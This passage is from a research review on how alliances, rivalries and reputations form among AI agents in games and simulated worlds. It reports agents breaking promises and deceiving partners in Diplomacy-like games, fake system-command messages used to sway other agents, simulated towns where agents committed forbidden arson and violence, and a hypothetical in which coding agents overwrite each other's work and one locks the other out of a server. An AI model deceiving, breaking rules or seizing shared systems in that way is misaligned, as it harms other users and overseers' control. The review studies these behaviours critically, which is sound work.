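A and C become hostile at about t = 0.83, leaving A and B allied against C. If the hostility between B and C had started at only −0.2, those two would have reconciled instead. The outcome depends on the strength of the ties as well as their signs.

A large network also reaches balance in this model from almost any starting values. Marvel and colleagues showed that the average friendliness at the start determines the kind of balance. If ties are random with an average above zero, all or nearly all agents end up in one friendly group. If the average is zero or below, they split into two hostile camps of about equal size. The ties then grow without limit in a finite time, so the equation describes how camps form but not how they behave afterwards.

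Networks may get stuck if agents change only one tie at a time. In a network of three mutually hostile camps, each made up of three friends, peace between two agents from different camps would balance three triads, one for each member of the third camp. But it would unbalance four others, one for each remaining member of their own two camps. If agents change a tie only when this increases the number of balanced triads, the three camps would therefore remain in place.

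Vaccario and colleagues found that the evidence for balance theory is strongest for the stability of individual triads and weakest for balance across entire systems. Some social networks with mutual ties fit the theory well, but results for biological and other networks are less settled. The conclusion for a given network also depends on how researchers measure balance and what they compare it with. For instance, if 80% of ties were positive and otherwise random, about 61% of triads (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8 × 0.2²) would be balanced by chance.

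### Triads of language models

Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, tested whether groups of three identical language-model agents would move towards balance. Each agent had a positive or negative view of each of the others, and these views did not have to be mutual. A triad therefore had six views and 2⁶ = 64 possible starting patterns. Cisneros-Velarde ran each pattern ten times for ten rounds, and all the agents updated their views simultaneously in each round.

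The prompt described the views as relationships, appraisals or opinions. When an agent decided how to regard another agent, the prompt included how both of them stood with the third. It also included the agent's own current view of the other under a rule called homophily, or the other's view of the agent under a rule called influence. The table shows how many of the 640 runs in each condition ended in balance, including Davis's weaker form.

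| Wording and rule | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship, homophily | 76.56% | 5.63% | Refused |
| Relationship, influence | 87.5% | 25.62% | 9.38% |
| Appraisal, homophily | 100% | 44.22% | 23.44% |
| Appraisal, influence | 54.69% | 0% | 7.81% |
| Opinion, homophily | 18.75% | 98.44% | 10.94% |
| Opinion, influence | 26.88% | 56.25% | 7.81% |

Only 5 of the 64 starting patterns (7.81%) were already balanced in this sense, so the Llama models usually moved towards balance. Mistral's two results of 7.81% match the starting share and provide no evidence of such a tendency. The effect of wording is hard to reconcile with a general social disposition. Under homophily, replacing "appraisal" with its near-synonym "opinion" lowered the larger Llama model's rate from 100% to 18.75% and raised the smaller one's from 44.22% to 98.44%.

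The type of balance also differed by model. In most balanced triads of the Llama models, all three agents were friendly with one another, and the larger Llama model never ended with three mutual enemies. Mistral produced that pattern more often than the others did.

Balanced triads did not always keep their initial signs. Among runs that started balanced, the signs were the same after ten updates in 46.67% of runs with Llama 3 70B, 16.67% with Llama 3 8B, and 84% with Mistral. The Llama 3 70B figure is somewhat misleading because a fifth of these runs began with three mutual enemies, a pattern that never lasted. About 58% of its other balanced runs were unchanged. Mistral's high figure seems to reflect inertia, since its views stayed the same over the last five updates in 99.78% of all runs, balanced or not.

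Results for triads did not hold for larger groups. With the relationship wording and homophily, groups of six or ten copies of Llama 3 8B reached Davis's form of balance in all ten runs, but groups of the larger model never did.

These models are now old, and a later test casts doubt on what the experiment measured. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critical review of social simulations with language models, reports that all six frontier models it tested could identify the purpose of Cisneros-Velarde's experiment from the prompts. Llama 3 70B may also have recognized the theory in the original experiment. In the condition where it always reached balance, 13.8% of its justifications used the word "dissonance", a term from the psychology behind the theory.

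The review's researchers repeated the triad experiment with Llama 3 70B, but gave the agents names and personalities and made them infer one another's ties from conversation. The share of balanced runs fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. When they introduced the changes separately, conversation alone made almost no difference, more varied personalities lowered the share by 14 percentage points, and hiding the purpose lowered it by 26 points. Agents whose two friends were enemies often remarked on the conflict but stayed friends with both.

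A third of the runs still ended in balance, so *The PIMMUR Principles* overstates the result when it concludes that balance vanishes under these conditions. General friendliness could produce such a figure. If each of the six views were independently positive 84% of the time, about 35% of triads would be wholly friendly. The retest also replaced the agents' direct positive or negative answers with a program that scored the sentiment of their descriptions, which may account for part of the drop. Because the retest used the original study's old model, it shows how much the design matters but not how current models would behave.

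### Contracts between learning agents

The language-model agents in these triads only stated attitudes and had nothing to win or lose. In a game called Gifting, Hughes and colleagues tested whether reinforcement-learning agents would form alliances for reward. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On its turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or discard it. The game ends after 15 turns, and the player with the most chips wins a payoff of 1, or shares it in a tie.

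If everyone discards, each player gets 1/3. If A and B give each other a chip and all other chips are discarded, they get 1/2 each and C gets nothing. But whichever ally receives a chip first can win alone by discarding instead of giving one back. Discarding every chip is an equilibrium at every stage of the game because a gift only helps a competitor.

Over ten training runs, independent learners settled into an equilibrium in which none gave chips and games ended in three-way draws. When the researchers replaced one learner with a program that copied a second learner's gifts, the second learner began to give chips and the pair achieved a two-way draw. A learner could learn to cooperate with a reliable partner, but learners starting from scratch did not become reliable partners for each other.

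The researchers then let agents make contracts. At each step, an agent could name a partner, the action it wanted from that partner and the action it promised in return. If two agents proposed the same deal, the program forced both to carry it out. Two agents that could make contracts consistently reached a two-way draw against a third that couldn't. When all three could, they competed for partners and the rewards became erratic. Across 50 games after training, agents that signed more contracts tended to end with more chips.

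In a second version, agents could break a contract but lost 1 point if they did not perform the promised action within six steps. At first they learned to avoid contracts, because agents acting at random usually broke them. Hughes and colleagues solved this by making the agents propose a matching contract at least half the time during training. The agents first signed contracts to discard, then learned to exchange gifts. Eventually two agents shared the prize and left the third with nothing. The agents gave fewer gifts than under binding contracts, probably because some still broke their promises.

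The agents learned on their own whom to ally with, but the researchers supplied the contracts and their enforcement. The erratic rewards among three contract-making agents suggest that each alliance lasted only one game. Contracts covered only single actions by two agents, so they would be hard to extend to tasks that require many steps of cooperation.

### Training with uncertain loyalties

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) changed the agents' training instead of giving them contracts. He put the agents into random groups in each training episode and had the members of each group share rewards in random proportions. An agent might receive two-thirds of its own reward and one-third of another's in one episode, then have no stake in that agent's success in the next.

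Each agent received only a noisy estimate of each of these proportions and a number indicating how unreliable the estimate was. Two agents could have different information about the same relation. An agent that does not know whether another is a friend has to judge by the other's conduct. Baker expected this uncertainty to teach agents to respond to cooperation and defection. To test them, he removed all reward sharing and noise, so that each agent's reward was only its own payoff.

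In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained only on their own rewards always ended in mutual defection. Agents trained with Baker's method cooperated with each other and defected more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. In a three-agent version, they also responded to how they had seen an agent treat another, even if they had never played that agent themselves.

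Prisoner's Buddy, a game for five agents, tested team formation. In each round, an agent chooses another or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, while the agent it chose gains 1. Sitting out is worth 0. With five agents, at least one is always left without a partner.

Agents trained only on their own rewards formed no teams and averaged 0. Baker's agents split into pairs that often lasted for most of the ten scoring rounds. In Baker's example of a temptation to betray a partner, Alice leaves Bob for Eve while Bob still chooses Alice, and Alice gets 3 points instead of the usual 2. But if Eve is already choosing Alice, Alice also gets 3 by staying with Bob, so she has less to gain from switching than the example suggests. The stable pairs are therefore better evidence that the agents can find and keep a partner than that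 they resist temptation.

In Oasis, a simulated physical world, alliances did more harm to the agent left out. Three agents had to eat to survive, but there was only enough food for two, and they could attack one another. An agent that died lost 100 points and had to wait at the edge of the area for 100 steps before returning. Among agents trained only on their own rewards, deaths were spread fairly evenly. Baker's agents died less often and earned more reward, but in some conditions a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. This suggests that two agents had allied and repeatedly attacked the third to keep it away from the food.

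Baker also changed parts of the method separately to see which ones mattered.

| Training condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Both agents receive identical noisy information | Mutual defection |
| Equally reliable but different estimates | Cooperation, often even with a constant defector |
| Equal reward sharing with no uncertainty | No reciprocity |
| Earlier versions of the agents sometimes act as opponents | Much more stable reciprocity |
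| All agents share rewards, with no separate groups | Less stable teams in Prisoner's Buddy |

The first two rows support Baker's explanation that agents learn to read each other's behavior when they have different information. But in two other games, both with shared resources, reward sharing worked just as well without uncertainty. Random reward sharing may be enough for cooperation in some games, but reciprocity requires more.

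Pairs that formed by themselves in Oasis controlled the food less well than two agents that Baker trained as a fixed team. Learning was also slow, with 1,000 training iterations requiring about 3.8 million episodes. Baker tested only small groups. Agents had learned to value some others' success before the test, so their willingness to form teams came partly from the designer, although the designer did not choose which agents paired up.

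### How alliances form and break in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers in the years before the First World War, and their alliances depend on promises that nothing enforces. Each turn, they negotiate and then reveal their orders simultaneously, so a player may discover an ally's betrayal only after it has happened. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that the game is zero-sum but that players still need coalitions to advance their plans or stop others.

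In 2022, Meta introduced two agents for the game Diplomacy. Diplodocus played the version without messages, where players can signal an alliance only through their moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes a human player who learned from its opening as Germany but would not copy all of it, because relying so heavily on one alliance felt "uncomfortably committal". Cicero, which combined a language model of 2.7 billion parameters with a planning system, played the full game with messages and reached human-level performance. In 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues attributed this success mainly to its strategy and less to its communication, so Cicero's victories are limited evidence that it managed alliances well.

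Cicero needed special training on human games, but the system in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) lets ordinary language models play the full game. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a smaller model, Devstral-Small. After each round of negotiation, the agents rated their relations with the other powers on a five-point scale from enemy (−2) to ally (+2). The researchers supplied these categories, but each power's rating depended on how the game went.

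Every model except Claude Opus 4 became more hostile towards the others as it gained territory, and the others generally became more hostile towards it. One simple explanation is that, under the rules, a leading power needs allies less, while its competitors all have a reason to stop it. OpenAI's o3 was unusual in keeping good relations despite a large army. It clearly outperformed Kimi-K2 when players could not negotiate, but the difference nearly disappeared when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 may have been reluctant to take territory from its allies, although they did not test this directly.

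They also tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. On average, the models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi-K2) of their promises, and broke them more often towards immediate neighbours. The rate depended strongly on the type of promise:

| Promise | Share broken, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Stay neutral | 10–30% |
| Defence, such as not attacking each other | 19–49% |
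| Join an attack | 60–78% |
| Support another power's units | 66–76% |

Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that models break the promises that restrict them most. Incompetence could also explain it, because the researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The models often wrote invalid orders, especially for support, while staying neutral may require no order. A language model judged which promises an agent had kept, and repeated judgements agreed only moderately.

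Conversation could sometimes change even firm hostility. In a separate experiment, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of negotiation to win any of them over. Apologies and lies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, though lies succeeded in only 11% of attempts. Messages disguised as system commands succeeded in 31%. All the other powers used Mistral-Small, so these figures may reflect that model's weaknesses more than how reconciliation works in general.

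*SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested stuck to simple patterns of communication instead of adapting to betrayals and new alliances. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the hypothesis that agents increasingly build alliances around a shared adversary as training proceeds. This would resemble the balanced triad of two friends with a common enemy.

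Newer models have played a simpler conquest game that also involves promises and betrayal. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of four players a secret goal of capturing two regions. Players could see only nearby territory, but they could negotiate in private and send troops to help one another. The agents used six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

In this game, agents did better when they could choose and change partners. The usual mix of models won 22.2% of games, compared with 12.3% when an agent could not negotiate and 16.7% when its prompt restricted it to one partner.

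The agents kept about 70% of their agreements, close to the 65% for people who played from the same starting positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%, but its private reasoning showed deception in 31.2% of negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the usual mix. An agent can evidently keep most of its agreements and still mislead its partners. The usual mix also negotiated with and attacked the same players less often than people did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro switched between cooperation and attack about as readily as people.

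One game shows why friendly messages are poor evidence of a partnership. Yellow formed alliances with Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive it and restored the alliance to get Blue's support. On turn 17, Yellow attacked Blue and won.

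## Whether relations last: memory, recognition and repeated runs

An alliance like the one between Yellow and Blue ends with the game. To carry a relation over to the next encounter, an agent must recognise the other agent, have some record of what that agent did, and base its own behaviour on that record. Tit-for-tat requires remembering only the opponent's last move, but a player that cannot tell whether it still faces the same opponent may punish a stranger for a previous opponent's defection.

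Agents can meet some of these requirements but not others. In Chicken Coop, dominance relationships weakened when the researchers hid opponents' index numbers, although the agents still learned from every fight. In Han and colleagues' games, the models generally relied more on their own last move than on their partner's.

A reinforcement-learning agent stores its record in the weights of its network. A language-model agent usually has fixed weights, so it needs a written record, either a full transcript or its own notes. Notes save space but lose detail. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how a memory can be summarized so many times that only the conclusion remains, without its original uncertainty. An agent that once noted that B might have deleted a file could later read only that B deletes files, and continue to distrust B after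 the evidence is gone.

### Reputations in repeated games of Avalon

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play 188 games of The Resistance: Avalon. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are evil, and only the evil players and a good player called Merlin know who is evil. Players take turns proposing a team for a mission, and everyone votes on the proposal. An evil player on the team can secretly make the mission fail. The good side wins by completing three missions, unless an evil player then correctly guesses who Merlin is.

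The results on reputation come from one sequence of 50 games among the same five agents, whose names never changed. The program assigned roles at random each time, so opponents in one game could be allies in the next. After each game, the program revealed all the roles, and every agent wrote a self-assessment and notes on the other players. In later games, an agent could read its last three self-assessments and its accumulated notes on the others.

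The agents described one another differently depending on which role the other had played. They called Alice "straightforward" 28 times after games in which she was good and once after she was evil. The counts were 27 and 0 for Bob, and 16 and 1 for Eve. With random roles, each would be good in about 30 of the 50 games, which is far too small an imbalance to explain these counts. Hindsight might explain them, because the agents already knew the roles when they wrote the notes, and the same cautious opening may look straightforward in a good player and subtle in an evil one.

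Players with better reputations were also chosen for missions more often. Ellawela counted positive words such as "trustworthy" in the notes from the first 20 games. Alice and Diana had the most (76 and 63), and Bob and Eve had the fewest (42 and 29). Over the next 30 games, Alice and Diana were on approved teams 150 times, 46% more than Bob and Eve, who were on them 103 times. The difference was still 38% after Ellawela excluded the times that leaders picked themselves.

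This is a correlation in a single sequence, and the comparison does not adjust for how often each player was evil in those 30 games. The agents might also have favoured some names without any memory. Ellawela ran 60 games without memory but reports only which side won. The evil side won 48 of them, compared with 40 of 60 matched games with memory, a difference that could easily be chance.

The agents used their memories in argument, referring to earlier games 105 times. By game 35, some were warning against relying on them. Bob told a leader that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player was now evil, and Eve suggested a new pair instead of the usual one. This caution was justified because roles were random, so having been good in the last game was no evidence that a player was good in this one. Past games could help identify a player's role only by showing how that player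 tended to behave in each role.

Evil players also exploited trust within a game by letting early missions succeed and sabotaging later ones. They did this in 9 of 12 games at the medium or high reasoning setting, and in 27 of 76 other five-player games at the low setting. The prompt told evil players to appear trustworthy while deceiving the others, so the deception itself was not emergent.

### When a longer record reduces cooperation

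*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that more memory did not help agents cooperate in most of the games studied. Two or three copies of the same model played one of four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, knowing that another round was very likely. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times.

The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves in some of these settings. In the Public Goods Game, players decide whether to contribute to a pool that benefits everyone.

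| Model and game | No rounds visible | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Public Goods | 0.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 50.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Public Goods | 65.6 | 100.0 | 74.9 | 64.6 | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Public Goods | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Agents with no record of earlier rounds usually cooperated little, which fits the theory of direct reciprocity. Cooperation was typically highest with a record of five rounds or fewer. As the record grew longer, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten. Some declines were small. In the Trust Game, where one player must rely on another to return a favour, Mistral-7B's cooperation fell from 37.8% with a record of two rounds to 34.8% with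 80.

A long record can do harm when players sometimes defect by accident. Suppose each of two players does so in 1% of its moves. The chance that the record contains at least one accidental defection is about 4% after two rounds (four moves, 1 − 0.99⁴) and about 80% after 80 rounds (160 moves, 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰). An agent that retaliates whenever it sees a defection in the record will therefore usually retaliate if it sees all 80 rounds, and its retaliation adds new defections to the record.

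Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the record or its content had reduced cooperation. They kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation in the Trust Game recovered substantially in all five models tested, so a long prompt alone had not caused the decline. When an agent that saw 80 rounds played one that saw only two, the agent with the longer record cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout.

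Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. In one game, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated when it gave only its decision, but cooperated 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. Its reasoning seems to have focused on past defections, making retaliation easier to justify. This is an extreme case because the researchers picked the game that was hardest for each model.

Models that kept cooperating when shown long records wrote more about future benefits in their reasoning. Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on such reasoning from the Public Goods Game, and its cooperation with 80 visible rounds rose by 14.7 to 79.3 points across the four games. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate more.

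### How memory can support both trust and retaliation

The two results are compatible because a group can become choosier about its partners while cooperating less overall. Ellawela measured which players the others favoured, and Liu and colleagues measured how often everyone cooperated.

The agents also had different ways to respond to a bad record. In Avalon, a leader could leave a distrusted player off the team and choose someone else. Agents in the social dilemmas had to keep playing the same opponents and could respond only by defecting. The Avalon agents also had a good reason to discount an old betrayal, because the traitor had been assigned an evil role for that game. A list of moves from a Prisoner's Dilemma gives no similar reason to discount a past defection.

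A long record can therefore make a relation more durable without making it friendlier. Gemma-3-12B's results in the Traveler's Dilemma fit this idea. In that game, both players do well if they make high claims, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other. With two visible rounds, the model's cooperation rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across runs. With 40, it was 42.4 points around an average of 63.4%, so some runs stayed cooperative while others collapsed. Early moves may have decided which relation formed, and the long record may then have preserved it.

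The language models had much longer records than CAPRI, but they had no rule for telling accidents from deliberate exploitation. Liu and colleagues tested only open-weight models, all now much weaker than the best models, so current agents may handle long histories better.

### One world, run ten times

A single run cannot rule out that a pair of agents stayed together by chance. Alisch and colleagues therefore ran their fifty-agent world ten times from the same starting point. The agents used the model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and each had a fixed persona and a memory that it wrote itself. They could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats. The runs differed only because of randomness in the model's output and the resulting timing of the agents' turns.

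Contact narrowed in every run. Nearly all the agents were in contact during the first hours, but by hour 65 the core of the network consisted of a few pairs. On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs reached the seven-hour threshold for a sustained pair. The average agent had about three sustained partners and had 58% of its sustained contact with one of them.

The researchers then counted how many pairs became sustained in several worlds and compared the counts with two chance baselines. The simpler one gives every pair the same 6.6% chance in each world. It is too easy to beat, because two very sociable agents will often end up together anyway. The stricter baseline keeps each agent's number of sustained partners in each world but shuffles who those partners are.

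| Pairs sustained in at least | Observed | Equal chance for every pair | Same sociability, shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 worlds | 174 | 167.9 | 188.8 |
| 3 worlds | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| 4 worlds | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 worlds | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Sociability explains the pairs that recurred in two or three worlds, but it does not fully explain why 23 pairs recurred in at least four, about 11 more than the stricter baseline predicts. These 23 are a small minority of the 544 pairs that became sustained in at least one world.

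If the same pair forms in repeated runs, that is also only weak evidence that the agents' shared history created their relation. Each run had a new history, so the cause must have been present at the start, most likely in their personas. In Chicken Coop, by contrast, the agents' ranks differed between populations, as we would expect if rank depended on history.

Even the modest recurrence appeared in only one configuration. In ten worlds with Llama 4 Scout, 11 pairs sustained contact in three or more worlds, fewer than the 21.4 expected under the stricter baseline, and no pair did so in four or more. Three other sets of personas also showed no excess, but they had only five worlds each, too few to detect an effect of the original size. Agents using Gemini 3.8 Flash sustained contact with 39 of their 49 possible partners, so there were hardly any exclusive pairs to study.

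The agents also had no goals to compete over, so they could drop a contact without losing anything. Alisch and colleagues expect networks to be broader when agents share a task or compete for scarce resources. For example, two agents that need the same machine may have to keep dealing with each other even if they don't get along.

### Predicting which pairs will last

Alisch and colleagues also looked for early signs that a pair would last. They used probes, simple measurements of a model's internal activity, to score each message for 11 emotions and 241 traits. When two agents expressed similar emotions in their first two hours, and those emotions were unusual for the group, the pair became sustained at 1.24 times the normal rate. For traits, the rate was 1.30 times normal. Similarity between the agents' personalities predicted little.

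Emotional expression at first contact added almost nothing to much simpler measures of activity. Two agents that talk a lot at first are likely to keep talking, whatever emotions they express. The researchers trained prediction models on nine worlds and tested them on the tenth, measuring how often a model ranked a pair that lasted above one that did not. Guessing would score 0.50. A model using only first-contact expression scored 0.65, while one using the amount and reciprocity of the pair's early conversation and how active the two agents had been before they met scored 0.75. Adding expression and all the other measures raised this only to 0.76.

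The Llama 4 Scout worlds also show that a single run can be misleading. In the first world, the emotional signal looked stronger than in the main configuration, at 1.39 times the normal rate. The average over all ten worlds was 1.04, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

### Exchanging memories and personas

If a relation depends on memory, transferring the memory to another agent should transfer the relation too. Alisch and colleagues tested this first with questionnaires and other tasks outside the running simulation. In a separate run, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, then swapped either personas or memories between this agent and each of twenty others. Both kinds of swap moved an agent's answers about 60% of the way towards the other agent's, and memory had a slightly larger effect. All twenty comparisons used the same authoritarian agent, so the relative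 effects of persona and memory might differ with another agent in its place.

The researchers then swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents in a running world, Leonard and Jacquelynn, who each had a different sustained partner. They left the agents' personas and accounts in place and ran the world for another day. For comparison, they also continued the same world without the swap.

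In the unchanged world, Leonard's partner, Mary, sent 574 messages to his account. After the swap, she sent it none and instead sent 30 to Jacquelynn's account, which now had Leonard's memory. That account had become very active, and it sent 37% of its messages to Leonard's former partners and 10% to Jacquelynn's. Mary was evidently responding more to how an account behaved than to the name on it.

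Only part of the relation moved, however. Mary sent far fewer messages than before, and Leonard's old account kept answering her posts because it still followed her on the platform, so the relation depended partly on a software setting. This was a single exchange observed for one day, so it demonstrates the method well but is limited evidence about relations in general.

### Roles that come from the model

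Agents that use different models may fall into different roles because each model behaves in its own way with everyone. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) studied this in 208 group discussions where agents had to plan a project, usually a food-delivery app with a budget of €50,000. Each agent's two-line prompt gave only its name in the group chat and the names of the others.

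Two language models classified each of the 13,786 messages by the behaviours it showed, such as taking the lead, agreeing with others or giving technical detail. El Kandoussi then compared the agents' profiles using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two agents show these behaviours in the same proportions and 0 when they have none in common.

| Group | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Seven different models, neutral names | 0.56 |
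| Same models, prompt without the list of other agents | 0.56 |
| Same models, prompt without the agent's own name | 0.68 |
| Same models, real model names | 0.77 |
| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 |
| Different models, empty prompt | 0.89 |

Different models took on more distinct roles than copies of one model, but only when the prompt told them something about their situation. With no prompt, the different models behaved as much alike as the copies. Removing either line alone from the prompt had no statistically significant effect.

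El Kandoussi argues that the roles came from interaction and were not defaults of the models, because only 4.2% of messages showed any of the behaviours when agents worked alone, compared with 64.3% in groups. But an agent working alone has nobody to lead or agree with, so each model could still have a default role that appears only in groups. A better test would place the same model in groups with different partners and check whether its role changes, since a default should stay the same.

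The profiles also describe how an agent treated the whole group, not how it treated any particular agent. The study shows how differences between models can look like a division of roles, but it provides no evidence of rivalry or partnership because the agents shared a task and had no opposed goals.

A model's defaults may also make agents look friendlier than their history warrants. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that conversations between language models were more repetitive and uniform than human ones and had much less disagreement. Friendly behavior between two such agents is therefore weaker evidence of a partnership than it would be between people.

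### Emergence or imitation

Language models learn familiar roles from human writing, so two agents that act out a betrayal or a reconciliation may be imitating a plot. None of these experiments tests this directly.

A relation can involve both imitation and emergence. A model may have learned from fiction how a betrayed ally behaves, while the events of the game determine which agent takes that role. The relation would still count as emergent in the sense used here, but the agents would not have invented the roles.

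In practice, it matters whether the relation depends on the agents' past interactions or on words that evoke a particular story. If it depends on the story, changing the names or the scene description should change the agents' conduct even when the record of their past stays the same. Changing that record should have a larger effect if the relation depends on their history.

Experiments have found both effects. Ye and colleagues found that the format of the prompt changed cooperation, and El Kandoussi found that agents became more alike when given their real model names. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, restored cooperation by rewriting the record of past moves.

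### Striking stories from a few runs

Many accounts of emergent roles rely on a few memorable agents. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), agents decide whether to visit a bar that becomes unpleasant when crowded. Agent 18 repeatedly left to make room for others, though its instructions didn't tell it to. The paper presents this as a social role that emerged from interaction. But some agent in any group will be the most considerate, and a single example cannot show whether the same role would appear again or whether Agent 18 would have behaved that way among agents it had not interacted with before.

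The best-known stories come from *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), in which the startup Emergence AI placed ten agents in each of five identical simulated towns for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used all four models. Agents could talk, vote, trade and write diaries. They also had tools for stealing, punching and setting buildings on fire, although the rules forbade these acts.

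| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | Frequent votes and no recorded crimes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Sustained violence and arson |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence, and every agent dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little crime and no votes |
| Mixed | 3 | Active politics and moderate violence |

The press presented this as a story about each model's character. Angelo (2026) reported in a headline that Grok "committed 180 crimes and went extinct within 4 days". Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* mentions romantic relationships, feuding factions and an agent that voted to remove itself and its partner after both had committed arson.

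Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that its overall outcome was consistent across runs, but their detailed results come from one representative run per town. They caution against ranking the models on this basis. Overall outcomes, such as the collapse of the Grok town, are therefore better supported than any particular romance or feud.

The design also supplied many of the roles. Each agent's prompt gave it a job, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and a tool let it choose from 20 labels for its relation to another agent, including "rival" and "best friend". The village simulation of two clans also set its categories in advance. Agents in the Gemini town declared 43 of the 90 possible one-way relations. This count includes every relation ever declared, even brief or unreciprocated ones, so it does not measure how long relations lasted.

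The mixed town is the most relevant to relations between agents. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and in 0.4% in the mixed one. Claude agents committed no violations in their own town and three in the mixed one, out of 8,168 actions. One agent committed all three, so they are weak evidence for reports that exposure to other models had made Claude misbehave.

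Norms are only one possible explanation for the large change in the Grok agents. The mixed town had three Grok agents instead of ten, so each had fewer aggressive neighbours, and mutual retaliation may have been less likely to build up. The paper is also inconsistent about the norms. It attributes the Grok agents' restraint to a "low-violation majority", yet describes the Claude agents in the same town as living among a "high-violation majority". The first description is closer to the truth, because two Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 violations.

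A sequel in September 2026 had eight towns with the same ten characters, according to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Seven towns used one model each, and the eighth used a mixture. The researchers staged three shocks: fraudulent messages on day 4, a false warning on day 10 that human lawmakers planned to shut the agents down, and, on day 13, a hacked tool for reading other agents' diaries.

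Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that agents accepted false information from one another without checking it and voted to remove another agent. Giving every town the same shock makes the towns' responses easier to compare. But with only one town per model, a difference between two towns could come from the models or from a chance event early in one town's run. Ten agents in the same town do not give ten independent results, because each reacts to what the others do.

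### A practical test for a lasting relation

Suppose coding agent B regularly gives up its place on a shared machine to agent A. A researcher can test whether this depends on their shared history by changing one part of the situation at a time.

| Change | Result if shared history explains the relation | Result that suggests another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from the beginning | A yields in some runs and B in others | B always yields, because of its prompt, model or position |
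| Restart from a point after the relation formed | B goes on yielding in most copies | The pattern soon disappears, as a chance streak would |
| Swap the agents' names or numbers | The agent that remembers yielding still yields | Yielding moves with the name or number |
| Exchange their memories | Yielding moves with the memory | B still yields, because of its persona, model or payoffs |
| Give B a new partner | B yields less, at least at first | B yields to everyone |

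Researchers need to restart the experiment more than once or twice. If A and B are interchangeable, the same agent will come out on top in all five of five runs about 6% of the time by chance, and in all ten of ten runs about 0.2% of the time. Detecting more complicated patterns takes more runs. Alisch and colleagues could detect their recurring pairs with ten worlds but usually not with five.

An agent's memory refers to others by name, so a researcher who swaps names must change them throughout both memories. Otherwise, the agents will attribute the past to the wrong partner. Exchanging memories also requires an unchanged copy of the same world for comparison, as in the experiment with Leonard and Jacquelynn, because the relation might have changed that day even without the exchange.

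The researcher should also ask each agent what it expects the other to do, because a role involves expectations as well as a pattern of behavior. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how norms form among language-model agents, expectations helped predict how much an agent would contribute next, even after accounting for its current contribution. Asking can change what an agent does, so Alisch and colleagues saved a copy of each agent and questioned the copy outside the running world.

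## Mistaking obstruction for hostility: escalation and truce

An agent that finds its work undone can see the damage but usually not the reason for it. If it wrongly suspects an attack, defending itself may turn another agent into a real opponent.

### How an overwritten program becomes a fight

Suppose agents A and B work on the same server, and neither knows that the other exists. A's user wants a program rewritten in the language Rust, and B's user wants the same program in Go. A conflict can then develop as follows:

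1. A installs its version, which replaces B's.
2. B finds its work gone and concludes that somebody is sabotaging it.
3. B reinstalls its version and sets up a program that restores it automatically.
4. A's version now disappears whenever A installs it, so A concludes that somebody is sabotaging its work.
5. A shuts B out of the server, and B looks for a way back in.

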